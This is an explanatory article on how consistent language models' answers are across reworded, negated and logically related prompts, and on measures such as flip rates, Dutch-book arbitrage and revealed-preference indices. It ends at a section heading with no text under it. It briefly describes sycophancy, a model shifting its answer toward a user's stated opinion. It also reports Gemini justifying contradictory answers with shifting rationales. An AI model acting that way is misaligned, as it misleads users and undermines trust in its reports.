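# Consistency of a language model's answers across related prompts

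## What does it mean for a model's answers to be consistent?

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text, and it works out each reply separately. Its answers are consistent if it gives the same answer to a question and a rewording of it, gives opposite answers to a claim and its negation, and does not deny anything that follows from claims it has affirmed. Researchers have tested models for consistency since at least 2019. Inconsistency is hard to notice in ordinary use because a person usually sees the answer to only one wording of a question.

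Suppose four people ask the same model about the Nile and the Amazon. Anna asks whether the Nile is longer than the Amazon, and the model answers yes, since most reference works list the Nile as longer. Ben asks whether the Nile exceeds the Amazon in length, and the model answers no, because some surveys trace the Amazon to a more distant source. Carla asks whether it is false that the Nile is longer than the Amazon, and the model answers no. David asks whether any river in the world is longer than the Amazon, and the model again answers no. Geographers dispute these lengths, so each answer is defensible alone, but the four cannot all be true, because Anna's and Carla's answers imply that the Nile is longer than the Amazon and the other two imply that it is not.

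A real model can give inconsistent answers to a question and its reverse. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro and, separately, whether the Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. The river is in India and the Salar, a salt flat, is in Argentina, so the right answers are no and yes. The model correctly answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 runs, and a typical reply based this on the hemispheres the two places are in. It wrongly answered no to the second question in 126 of 200 runs, and a typical reply instead argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

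### How a model produces an answer

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model mathematically as a probability distribution over whole texts, then extends the definition to prompts. Given a prompt x, the model assigns a probability p(y | x) to every possible answer y. It builds an answer from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, and adds it to the text. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token.

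Information passes from one conversation to the next only if someone puts it into the prompt. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its programming interface as stateless, meaning that for the model to take account of earlier turns, a developer must resend the whole conversation with each request, unless they use a beta feature that keeps a conversation on the server for a few minutes. Within one conversation, a model can read its earlier answer and match it. But Anna's and Ben's conversations share only the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training has set, so any agreement between the answers they get must come from those parameters.

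Training sets those numbers in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a complete recipe for an open model. It begins with pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, in which the model learns to give a high probability to the token that comes next. Supervised fine-tuning follows, on about 2.3 million prompts with model responses. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the objective of this stage as the sum of log p(y | x) over all pairs of a prompt x and a response y, which training tries to maximize.

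The later stages use feedback. The Olmo team collected a better and a worse response to each of 200,000 prompts, and used direct preference optimization to train the model to favour the better one. The last stage was reinforcement learning, on about 105,000 prompts. The model writes several responses to a prompt, each response receives a reward, and training makes the responses with rewards above the group's average more likely. The reward may come from a second model that has learned human preferences or, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains, from a fixed rule that checks the answer. Pres and colleagues write the quantity to maximize as the expected reward(x, y), summed over prompts.

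Preference tuning and reinforcement learning compare responses, but only responses to the same prompt. Such training is pointwise, meaning that no loss or reward at any stage depends on how the answers to two different prompts relate.

*BECEL*, a set of consistency tests by Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2022), gives the example of a model that answers ten true-or-false items in two versions and gets eight right in each. Its errors fall on different items in each version, so it contradicts itself on four of the ten. If it had missed the same two items both times, its accuracy would still be 80% but it would never have contradicted itself. A pointwise reward for correct answers gives both cases the same total. If the error rates on two versions of a question set are e₁ and e₂, the share of conflicting pairs lies between |e₁ − e₂| and e₁ + e₂. The error rates therefore limit how inconsistent the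 model can be, and a model with no errors would be consistent even if it had never been trained for consistency.

### The general definition

Pres and colleagues define consistency by two relations. R is a relation between prompts, such as "these two ask the same thing", and S is a relation between answers, such as "these two agree". A model is consistent with respect to R and S if, whenever R holds between the prompts, S holds between its answers. As a score:

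φ = 1[R(x₁, …, xₙ) → S(y₁, …, yₙ)] − 1

The bracket equals 1 when the implication is true and 0 when it is false, so φ is 0 for a consistent set of answers and −1 for a violation. An implication counts as true when its first half is false, so unrelated prompts never produce a violation. The table applies the scheme to Anna's question.

| Relation to "Is the Nile longer than the Amazon?" | Related prompt | What the answers must satisfy |
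|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Does the Nile exceed the Amazon in length? | Same answer |
| Irrelevant remark | I'd love it to be the Amazon. Is the Nile longer than the Amazon? | Same answer |
| Another language | Le Nil est-il plus long que l'Amazone ? | Same answer, in French |
| Negation | Is it false that the Nile is longer than the Amazon? | Opposite answer |
| Entailment | Is any river longer than the Amazon? | Yes, if the original answer was yes |
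| Probability identity | How likely is it that the Nile is not longer? | This probability and that of the original claim add up to 100% |

A model's answer should stay the same when a prompt is reworded, translated or given an irrelevant remark. This property is called invariance, and it means that f(g(x)) = f(x), where f is the model, x is the prompt and g is the change to it. One failure of invariance is sycophancy, the tendency of a model to shift its answer towards an opinion the user has voiced. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reviews other failures, in which models gave different facts or medical advice depending on the language of the question.

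When a yes-or-no question is negated, the model's answer should switch between yes and no. Pres and colleagues call this kind of structured change equivariance and write it as f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)), where f gives the model's answer, g negates the question and g′ swaps yes and no. Similarly, a model's stated probabilities are coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. Giving a claim 70% and its negation 50% is incoherent because the two must add up to 100%.

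Entailment runs in one direction only. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (2022) uses the questions "Is a sparrow a bird?", "Does a bird have feet?" and "Does a sparrow have feet?". A model that answers yes to the first two must also answer yes to the third to be consistent. But a model that answers no to the first can give either answer to the third without contradicting itself.

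Choosing S takes some care. One example from Pres and colleagues is the rule that contradictory statements must receive contradictory verdicts. This works in their case, where training has already fixed one of the statements as true, but it is too strict as a general rule. "The treaty dates from March" and "the treaty dates from April" cannot both be true, but both can be false, so a model can reject both and still be consistent. Negation does not always change the correct answer either. Jang and colleagues point out that a news item about a footballer signing a contract belongs under sport, and so does its negation. Some tests also allow the answer "cannot be determined", including the one in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026). That answer should stay the same when the question is negated.

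### Accuracy, repeatability and majority votes

A model can give consistent answers that are wrong. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) compared several models with a baseline that ignores the subject of the question and always gives the most common answer for that type of question, such as the same city for everyone's birthplace. The baseline was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate. The large version of BERT, a Google model from 2018 that fills in blanks, was 61.1% consistent and 48.1% accurate. Any measure based only on agreement will give a high score to a model that, like the baseline, agrees with itself without using any information about the subject.

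Some measures require answers to be both consistent and correct. Gu and Chen grouped questions into families of five, each with a base question and four logical reformulations, and counted a family only if the model answered all five correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, without extended reasoning, got 98.9% of the base questions right and 60.3% of the families. The gap comes mostly from errors on reformulations of base questions that the model answered correctly.

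Asking a question again word for word tests repeatability rather than consistency across related prompts, although *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) calls it answer consistency. Kalai and colleagues asked the DeepSeek-V3 model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Sampling is enough to explain the variation. Setting the temperature to zero should remove all variation but in practice does not, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces what remains to the way servers group requests into batches. Batch size depends on how busy the server is and affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which can slightly change the sum because the numbers are rounded. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found the effect negligible for tokens whose probability is close to 0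 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

A model that always answers yes to one wording of a question and no to another is perfectly repeatable but inconsistent. Sampling can also produce conflicting answers when the wording has no effect. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 60% under both wordings, two sampled answers will differ in 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of trials. Novikova and colleagues therefore separate tests that vary the input from tests that repeat it, and warn that a high temperature can make a model look less consistent than it is.

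Self-consistency, a method introduced by Xuezhi Wang and colleagues, samples many chains of reasoning for one prompt and returns the most frequent final answer. This makes the answer to that prompt more stable, but it doesn't connect it to the answers to other prompts. It can even make answers to related prompts disagree more often. If a model says yes 60% of the time to one wording of a question and 40% of the time to another, single samples disagree in 52% of trials, while majority votes over many samples give yes to the first and no to the second almost every time.

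### When answers should differ

Many differences between answers are harmless or even desirable. Some questions have several right answers. Greece borders both Albania and Bulgaria, so a model that names Albania under one phrasing and Bulgaria under another is right both times. Elazar and colleagues left out relations such as "shares a border with" for this reason. They also did not count a city and its country as conflicting birthplaces. A user who asks for the case against a proposal, or for a character's opinion in a story, is not asking for the model's own verdict, so the answer may differ from it. Novikova and colleagues note that variety is useful in itself for brainstorming.

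Wording can also carry evidence. "Is the Nile still longer than the Amazon?" hints at a new survey. A user who reports a measurement gives the model a reason to reconsider, unlike one who reports a preference. Pres and colleagues treat a user's declared values similarly. In their view, people with the same profile should get answers that agree in substance, while people whose principles conflict on the matter should get different ones. In these cases, either the definition's R does not hold or its S requires something other than sameness. The hard part is often deciding which remarks are irrelevant, which the formula does not settle.

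The phrase "south of" is ambiguous, and a consistent model may adopt either reading as long as it keeps to it. Gemini did not, because it treated the phrase as having no useful meaning across continents but compared hemispheres without difficulty in the question about the river. Contradictions remained after Arcuschin and colleagues filtered out question pairs ambiguous enough to allow the same answer to both, and also in a further test that compared latitudes only between places at nearly the same longitude. Letting models answer "N/A" made contradictions slightly less frequent for most models but did not eliminate them.

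### From rewordings to wider relations

Early tests focused on invariance. Elazar and colleagues wrote 328 phrasings of 38 factual relations, such as "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on", and checked whether a model gave the same answer for each phrasing of a relation. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) applied the method to multilingual models. In the same year, BECEL tested logical relations as well as rewording. It covered negation, symmetry (swapping two contradictory sentences should not change the model's answer), transitivity, and what its designers called additivity (two positive reviews joined together should still count as positive).

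Researchers later proposed many more definitions of consistency. In 2025, Novikova and colleagues found no agreed definition, and some of those in use conflicted. Pres and colleagues propose the R-and-S scheme as both a definition and a training target. It covers most of these definitions and extends to a model's statements about itself. If a model's stated accuracy on mathematics questions is 70%, it is consistent in this wider sense only if it answers about 70% of them correctly.

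## How is consistency measured?

A group of related answers is either consistent or inconsistent under the definition by R and S. To compare models, researchers have to combine the results for many groups into one number, and they do this differently for labels such as yes and no, ratings, probabilities and choices. The same answers can score well on one measure and badly on another.

### Agreement and flip rates

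Suppose a model answers five wordings of a yes-or-no question, saying yes to four and no to one. The wordings form ten pairs and the answers match in six of them, so the pairwise agreement is 60%. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) gives the general formula for one question:

P = Σ n(n − 1) / (V(V − 1))

Here V is the number of wordings, n is the number that received a particular answer, and the sum runs over the possible answers. P is the chance that two different wordings picked at random get the same answer. The model's score is the average of P over all questions.

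*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) uses another formula, 1 − H/log V, where H is the Shannon entropy of the answers, a measure of their spread, and V is the number of answers collected. The score is 1 if all the answers agree and 0 if all differ. With five answers, a four-to-one split scores 0.69 and a three-to-two split scores 0.58, although their pairwise agreement is 60% and 40%. A yes-or-no question asked in five wordings cannot score below 0.58, because five answers cannot all differ when there are only two options. Entropy scores are therefore hard to compare between questions with different numbers of options.

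The flip rate is the share of questions a model answers correctly in their original wording but gets wrong after a rewording, out of all the questions it originally answers correctly. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports this rate and its reverse, the share of wrong answers that become right. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and rewording turns 8 right answers wrong and 8 wrong answers right. Its accuracy is still 80%, but the flip rate is 8/80 = 10% and the reverse rate is 8/20 = 40%.

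Measured consistency depends on how changes in answers are counted. *Same Question, Different Answers* compares the original answer with the majority answer across the rewordings, so a model that answers the original question and three of five rewordings correctly is not counted as having flipped. The paper also reports the share of questions whose rewordings receive at least two different answers, which counts this case as inconsistent.

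Work on medical images uses "flip" for any change of answer, right or wrong. Flip rates can be calculated per question or per pair, where a pair is a question and one of its rewordings. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a question with four rewordings, one of which changes the answer. The question-level rate is 100%, because at least one rewording changed the answer, and the pair-level rate is 25%. The question-level rate rises with the number of rewordings. For MedGemma-4B, a model that reads medical images, *PSF-Med* (2026) reports a question-level rate of 12.4% on chest X-ray questions with three rewordings and 15.1% on those with four, while the pair-level rate stayed at 4.8%. If flips were independent, a pair-level rate of 4.8% would produce question-level rates of 13.7% and 17.9%. The observed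 rates are lower, which suggests that flips cluster in certain questions.

Comparing labels also misses changes in confidence. The work on medical models therefore computes a margin, log p(yes) − log p(no), and averages its absolute change when the question is reworded. If p(yes) falls from 95% to 55%, the answer remains yes but the margin falls by 2.74, whereas a fall from 51% to 49% flips the answer but lowers the margin by only 0.08.

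A model that always says yes is consistent, but its answers carry no information. The baseline of Elazar and colleagues has the same problem. To guard against this, *Flip-Flop Consistency* reports both agreement and F1, a measure of how well the model's labels match the correct ones. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* counts consistent but wrong answers separately. For GPT-5.5, the rate of such answers ranged from 3.5% to 9.7%, depending on the type of check.

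### Equal accuracy, different consistency

A benchmark with one wording per question cannot distinguish a model that lacks some knowledge from a model that fails on some phrasings. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, proposed a score to tell the two apart. They collected 7,782 rewordings of 1,000 commonsense reasoning problems from crowdworkers and validated them all by hand. A rewording had to preserve the correct answer and fit the situation, but it did not have to be an exact synonym. In one problem, a man stands at a grocery checkout, and the model must judge whether the fact "The man got a discount" makes it more likely that he is smiling. That fact could be reworded as "The man saved 10% with a coupon".

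Their score, P_C, is the probability that a model is either right on both or wrong on both of two wordings of the same problem. Let θ be the share of a problem's wordings that the model gets right. The chance of two right answers is θ² and the chance of two wrong ones is (1 − θ)², so averaging over problems gives

P_C = E[θ²] + E[(1 − θ)²] = 1 − 2E[θ(1 − θ)]

The table applies this to three imaginary models, each of which answers ten problems in five wordings.

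| Model | Results | Accuracy | P_C | Share of variance due to wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Eight problems right in every wording, two wrong in every wording | 80% | 1.00 | 0% |
| B | Five problems right in every wording, five right in three wordings out of five | 80% | 0.76 | 75% |
| C | Every problem right in four wordings out of five | 80% | 0.68 | 100% |

For model B, half the problems have θ = 1 and contribute 1. The other half have θ = 0.6 and contribute 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, so the average is 0.76. The last column divides the variance of correctness into within-problem and between-problem parts. The total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for all three models. The within-problem part is E[θ(1 − θ)], which for model B is half of 0.24, or 0.12. This is 75% of the total. Model A's errors all come from two problems that it cannot solve in any wording, while model C can solve every problem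 and fails only on particular phrasings.

The minimum possible P_C depends on the model's accuracy, a. P_C is lowest when every problem has the same θ, as for model C, and then equals a² + (1 − a)². This minimum is 0.68 at 80% accuracy and 0.905 at 95%. A P_C of 0.91 is therefore close to the worst possible at 95% accuracy but good at 80%, so comparing two models' scores makes sense only if their accuracy is similar.

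Model C's pairwise agreement is 60%, lower than its P_C of 68%, because θ² includes the chance of drawing the same wording twice, which always agrees with itself. P_C therefore overstates consistency when each problem has only a few wordings. It also suits questions with two possible answers better than questions with more, because it counts two different wrong answers as a match.

### Groups of linked answers

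A measure of consistency under entailment must account for direction, because one answer can imply another without the reverse being true. *Logical Implications for Visual Question Answering Consistency* (2023) tested models that answer questions about images, using pairs of questions in which one answer (the premise) implies the other (the conclusion). A model violates the implication when it affirms the premise and denies the conclusion, and the consistency ratio is the share of pairs without a violation. A model that denies every premise therefore gets a perfect ratio, whatever it says about the conclusions.

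Checking statements in pairs can miss inconsistencies among three or more. Suppose a model says that the Nile is longer than the Amazon, that the Amazon is longer than the Yangtze, and that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three cannot. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (2025) therefore defines a set of statements as inconsistent if any group of two or more of them is logically inconsistent.

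*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) scores bundles of questions in this way. Its main measure is the share of bundles in which all the model's answers can be true together. Three further measures describe how a bundle fails. If the three claims about rivers come first in a bundle of five and the last two answers cause no further conflict, they work out as follows:

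- The answers are compatible after the first and second questions but not after the third, fourth or fifth, so the share of steps without a contradiction is 2/5.
- A new contradiction appears at one step out of five, which gives a contradiction density of 1/5.
- Changing one of the three claims makes the set compatible again, so the revision cost is 1.

Unlike a pass-or-fail score, the revision cost distinguishes a model that gives one inconsistent answer in a long bundle from a model whose answers conflict throughout. As with the question-level flip rate, longer bundles offer more chances to fail, so results from bundles of different lengths are not comparable. The test also allows the answer "unknown". If that answer commits a model to nothing, a model could avoid every contradiction by always giving it. The paper also reports accuracy and a separate score for the "unknown" label.

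### Ratings that vary at random

For numerical ratings, a measure of consistency has to separate sampling noise from the effect of the wording. Caspar Oesterheld faced this problem in a preliminary experiment in which models scored critiques on philosophical and other conceptual topics. He used 398 slightly reworded critiques, which models wrote and he approved by hand, and took 20 to 40 samples for each wording.

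Let X be the model's rating of the original critique and Y its rating of the rewording. The quantity of interest is (E[X] − E[Y])², the squared difference between the ratings that the model would give on average over infinitely many samples. The obvious estimate is the squared difference of the sample means, (X̄ − Ȳ)², but it is too high on average. For any random quantity D, the average of D² equals the square of D's average plus the variance of D. Applied to D = X̄ − Ȳ, this gives

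E[(X̄ − Ȳ)²] = (E[X] − E[Y])² + Var(X̄ − Ȳ)

The variance of a mean of n independent samples is the variance of one sample divided by n, and the variances of independent quantities add up even when one is subtracted from the other. The last term is therefore (Var X + Var Y)/n, and subtracting it gives an unbiased estimate:

(X̄ − Ȳ)² − (Var X + Var Y)/n

The true variances are unknown, but the usual sample estimates are also unbiased and require only two samples per wording. Oesterheld squares the difference because no similar unbiased estimate seems to exist for the absolute difference.

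Suppose a model's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.2 (a variance of 0.04) for both wordings, and n is 20. The correction is then 0.08/20 = 0.004. A model with the same average rating for both wordings would score 0.004 on average on the uncorrected measure, as if the two ratings differed by about 0.06. If the sample means are 0.62 and 0.55, the uncorrected value is 0.0049 and the corrected value is 0.0009. If they are 0.60 and 0.57, the corrected value is −0.0031. The estimate can be negative even though a true squared difference cannot, and replacing negative estimates with zero would bring back the bias when the results are averaged over many critiques.

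A model can do well on this measure by giving almost everything the same rating. Oesterheld therefore divides the result by the variance of the model's ratings across the whole dataset. Suppose one model's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.01 across all critiques and change by 0.01 when a critique is reworded, while another model's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.25 and change by 0.05. Before the division, the first model scores 0.0001 and the second 0.0025, so the first looks 25 times more consistent. After the division, the first scores 0.0001/0.0001 = 1 and the second 0.0025/0.0625 = 0.04, so the second looks more consistent.

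Oesterheld notes that the division creates its own loophole. A judge that often gives ratings of exactly 0 or 1 has a high overall variance, which lowers its score, and such extreme ratings may also be easier to keep stable when the wording changes.

### Probabilities and Dutch books

Stated probabilities allow a stricter test, because the laws of probability connect forecasts to one another. A Dutch book is a set of bets at someone's stated probabilities that makes that person lose whatever happens. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that the probabilities stated for a finite collection of events are coherent, meaning that a single probability distribution could produce them all, if and only if no Dutch book exists against them. Coherence rules out a Dutch book because every combination of bets at those probabilities has an expected profit of zero under that distribution,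 and a combination that averages zero cannot make a profit in every outcome.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turned the theorem into a measure. They treat a model's probability pᵢ for event i as the price of a bet that pays 1 if the event happens. An arbitrageur, a trader who looks for riskless profits, chooses a stake bᵢ for each event, and a negative stake is a bet against it. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it does not. The arbitrage profit is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee when the stakes add up to at most 1 in size:

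profit = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

This is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. Its inputs are the probabilities and the logical relations between the events. It doesn't use the events' outcomes, so it also works for forecasts about the distant future.

One of their examples concerns the next day's return on a stock, measured in standard deviations. A model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The last range combines the first two, so its probability should be their sum, 0.7833. The trader buys a bet on each of the two smaller ranges for a total of 0.7833 and sells a bet on the combined range for 0.8167. If the return falls between −1 and 1, the trader receives 1 from one of the bets bought and owes 1 on the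 bet sold. Otherwise, no bet pays out. The trader keeps 0.0334 in either case. Three bets of size 1 make a total stake of 3, so the profit per unit staked is 0.0334/3 = 0.01113.

The arbitrage profit also measures how far the probabilities are from coherence. Raising each part by 0.01113 and lowering the union by 0.01113 closes the gap of 0.0334. No coherent set of probabilities is closer, because the three corrections together must close that gap, so at least one must be a third of it or more. Andrews and Sarkar prove that the arbitrage profit always equals the largest single correction in the best possible repair.

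The proof has two halves. Suppose that changing each probability by at most δ would make the whole set coherent. At the coherent prices no guaranteed profit is possible, and the actual prices differ from them by at most δ per unit staked, so the trader cannot guarantee more than δ. For the other half, let π be a probability distribution over the outcomes. A trader's worst outcome is as bad as the worst average over all distributions, so the profit can be written with a minimum over π. The minimax theorem then allows the maximum over bets and the minimum over distributions to change places:

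profit = max over b of [ min over π of Σᵢ bᵢ((Mπ)ᵢ − pᵢ) ] = min over π of [ maxᵢ |(Mπ)ᵢ − pᵢ| ]

Here (Mπ)ᵢ is the probability of event i under π. Once π is fixed, the best bet puts the whole stake on the event with the largest error, so the profit equals that error.

This result also shows how much incoherence rounding can cause. A probability rounded to four decimal places is off by at most 0.00005, so rounding alone cannot produce a profit larger than that. If a model answered in whole percentages, the limit would be 0.005, nearly half the profit in the stock example.

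The profit reflects only the largest correction, so it is the same whether one pair of forecasts is off by a given amount or a hundred unrelated pairs are each off by that amount. It also depends on which events the researchers ask about. Adding events can raise the profit but never lower it, because the trader can ignore the new ones. Andrews and Sarkar made this choice less arbitrary in their basic test by dividing returns into four ranges and asking about every event that can be built from them except the impossible one and the certain one, which leaves 14. A model that passes this test may still give incoherent forecasts about events that involve two stocks or two days.

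The measured profit can also depend on when repeated answers are averaged. Averaging the answers to each question before computing the profit gives a result no higher than computing the profit for each set of answers and then averaging the profits. Andrews and Sarkar used the second method for their main results on one model, GPT-OSS-120B, which they asked each question five times.

A forecaster can be coherent without knowing anything about the events it forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150%. These forecasts are perfectly coherent for any set of events. They also caution that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may not correspond to anything the model believes.

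### Ten checks for forecasters

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, test one small group of forecasts at a time. They took questions from prediction websites and questions based on news articles, and had GPT-4o combine them into related questions. They then used a model to reject groups in which the logical relation did not hold, because a badly written negation would make a coherent forecaster look incoherent. The ten checks below use p for the stated probability.

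| Check | What the forecasts must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Negation | p(P) + p(not P) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | p(P) = p(Q), if P and Q are equivalent |
| Consequence | p(P) ≤ p(Q), if P implies Q |
| And-or | p(P) + p(Q) = p(P or Q) + p(P and Q) |
| And | p(P and Q) is at least p(P) + p(Q) − 1 and at most the smaller of p(P) and p(Q) |
| Or | p(P or Q) is at least the larger of p(P) and p(Q) and at most p(P) + p(Q) |
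| But | p(P or Q) = p(P) + p(Q and not P) |
| Conditional | p(P) × p(Q given P) = p(P and Q) |
| Double conditional | p(P) × p(Q given P) × p(R given P and Q) = p(P and Q and R) |
| Expected evidence | p(P) = p(P given Q) × p(Q) + p(P given not Q) × (1 − p(Q)) |

Paleka and colleagues also measure violations by the profit a trader can guarantee. If prices were fixed, a trader with a Dutch book could make an unlimited profit. Andrews and Sarkar prevent this by limiting the stakes, whereas Paleka and colleagues let trades move the prices. In their logarithmic market, a trader who moves the price of a claim from p to p′ earns log p′ − log p if the claim is true and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it is false. The score is the largest total profit that a trader can guarantee by choosing new prices.

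Take a forecaster who gives a claim 0.5 and its negation 0.6. The second forecast implies 0.4 for the claim itself, so there is a cross-format gap of 0.1, meaning that the model gives one claim probabilities 0.1 apart when asked in two equivalent ways. The trader moves both implied prices to a common value p and earns log(p²/(0.5 × 0.4)) if the claim is true and log((1 − p)²/(0.5 × 0.6)) if it is false. The guaranteed profit is largest when these are equal, which happens at p ≈ 0.449. Both then come to about 0.01. For any claim x, the general formula is

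V = −2 log( √(p(x)(1 − p(not x))) + √((1 − p(x)) p(not x)) )

The formula for paraphrases is the same, with the second wording's probability in place of 1 − p(not x). If a model forecasts 0.7 for one wording and 0.4 for the other, the score is 0.095. Paleka and colleagues also derived a formula for the conditional check and computed the scores for the other checks numerically. They count a check as failed if the score is 0.01 or more, which is roughly the score for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6.

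The arbitrage profit for 0.5 and 0.6 is 0.05, half the gap, because moving each forecast by 0.05 makes them add up to 1. The two measures use different units and can also rank violations differently. Forecasts of 0.89 for a claim and 0.01 for its negation add up to 0.9, which is also 0.1 away from 1, so their arbitrage profit is again 0.05. In the logarithmic market they score 0.057, more than five times the score for 0.5 and 0.6. Paleka and colleagues consider it counterintuitive in many applications to treat these two cases equally. The forecast for the negation gives it a probability of 1%, while the forecast for the claim implies 11%, a difference that matters a great deal to someone insuring against the negation. However, the logarithmic score has no upper limit, so a few contradictions between near-certain forecasts can dominate an average.

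They offer a second metric based on statistical noise. It imagines a forecaster who simulates the future n times and reports how often each event occurs, so that honest forecasts vary a little by chance. For negation, the score is the distance of the two forecasts from a total of 1, divided by a term proportional to the expected noise:

v = |p(x) + p(not x) − 1| / √( p(x)(1 − p(x)) + p(not x)(1 − p(not x)) + 0.001 )

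The small constant prevents division by zero. With n = 400 and a 99% confidence level, the limit is 0.129. A pair of forecasts of 0.5 and 0.59 scores 0.128 and just passes, while a pair of 0.5 and 0.6 scores 0.143 and fails. The choice of 400 sets how strict the test is and does not estimate how much any particular model varies.

Empty consistency is a serious problem when checks are used separately. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who always answers 50% passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. By the conditions in the table, this forecaster also passes the consequence, "and-or", "and" and "or" checks, for a total of seven out of ten. A forecaster who always answers 0% passes every check except negation. It is harder to pass a mixture of checks with a constant answer, but a forecaster who is certain of one complete account of the future would still pass all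 ten.

Separate checks can also miss contradictions that appear only when several forecasts are considered together. Suppose three candidates are running for one post, and a model gives each a 40% chance of winning. It gives each pair an 80% chance that one of the two will win and no chance that both will. Every pair passes the and-or check, but the three individual chances add up to 120%. Andrews and Sarkar's linear program would detect this if all three forecasts were in the same set. Given only the three individual forecasts, it returns a profit of about 0.067, which is the amount each forecast must fall to go from 40% to a third.

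### Choices and the cost-efficiency index

A model that recommends purchases or investments can make contradictory choices even if it never outputs a probability. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes testing such choices for consistency with a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat. An evaluator gives the model a budget and a list of prices, prompts it to choose a basket of goods, and repeats this with other prices and budgets.

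A shopper who buys basket A when basket B costs no more reveals a preference for A over B. If the shopper also reveals a preference for B over C, the two choices form a chain that reveals a preference for A over C. Under the generalized axiom of revealed preference, a shopper who reveals a preference for A over B, directly or through a chain, never buys B when A is cheaper. A utility function assigns a number to every basket, and it explains a set of purchases if the shopper always buys a basket with the highest number within the budget. Afriat's theorem states that a finite set of purchases satisfies the axiom if and only if some continuous, concave utility function that increases with the amount of each good explains all of them.

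Suppose apples cost $2 and loaves $1 on Monday, and a model buys four apples and two loaves for $10. On Tuesday apples cost $1 and loaves $2, and it buys two apples and four loaves, also for $10. Each basket would have cost only $8 on the other day, so the model could have afforded either basket both times. Its Monday purchase therefore reveals a preference for Monday's basket, and its Tuesday purchase reveals the opposite preference. These preferences form a cycle, so no utility function that increases with the amount of each good can explain both choices.

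The critical cost efficiency index measures the size of such violations. A revealed preference counts only if the rejected basket cost at most a fraction e of what the shopper spent, and the index is the largest e at which the purchases satisfy the axiom. In the example, the rejected basket cost 80% of the spending on both days. Both comparisons therefore count when e is above 0.8, which leaves the cycle in place, and neither counts when e is below 0.8. This gives an index of 0.8, and an index of 1 normally means full consistency.

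Removing one link breaks a cycle, so the index depends on the weakest link. If the rejected basket had cost 50% of what was spent on the first day and 99% of what was spent on the second, the index would be 0.99, even though the first day's choice was far more wasteful.

The index can be 1 even when the purchases violate the axiom. Suppose apples and loaves each cost $1 on Monday, and the model buys three apples and one loaf for $4 when one apple and three loaves would have cost the same. On Tuesday apples still cost $1 but loaves cost $2, and the model buys one apple and three loaves for $7 when Monday's basket would have cost $5. These choices contradict each other, but with any e below 1, the second basket no longer counts as affordable on Monday, so the contradiction disappears. Andrews proves that such ties have probability zero if the prices are drawn at random from continuous distributions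 and the model spends its whole budget.

Money-pump indices avoid this flaw. They measure how much money a trader could make from the inconsistent shopper. In the original example, a trader could buy each basket for $8 on the day the model did not choose it and sell it for $10 on the day it did, making $4 in total. These indices are positive exactly when the purchases violate the axiom, but a tiny change in a purchase can make them jump, which Andrews considers a disadvantage for training.

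The results of choice tests depend heavily on the budgets used. If only the budget changes and prices stay the same, a model that spends all its money cannot violate the axiom, whatever it buys. An earlier study of GPT-3.5 found average index values above 0.997, but it used only two goods and a limited number of budgets, and Andrews expects richer tests to be more demanding. A model that always spends everything on apples also passes, since a utility function that counts only apples explains its choices. Andrews accepts the general point that the theorem guarantees only that some objective explains the choices, not that the objective is a good one.

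Measured consistency also depends on which answers researchers attribute to the same decision-maker. Andrews recommends giving the model one fixed role for each batch of questions, because it is unclear whether a model should choose the same way as a retirement adviser and as a grocery shopper.

A model's probabilities may be coherent and its purchases consistent without the two matching. For example, it might assign rain a low probability and yet invest as if rain were almost certain. Andrews uses a 2015 theorem for this case, by the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, which specifies when a single set of beliefs and a single concave utility function can explain a series of investments that pay off in different circumstances. Andrews found no study that had applied this test to language models.

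## How consistent are current models on facts, logic and forecasts?

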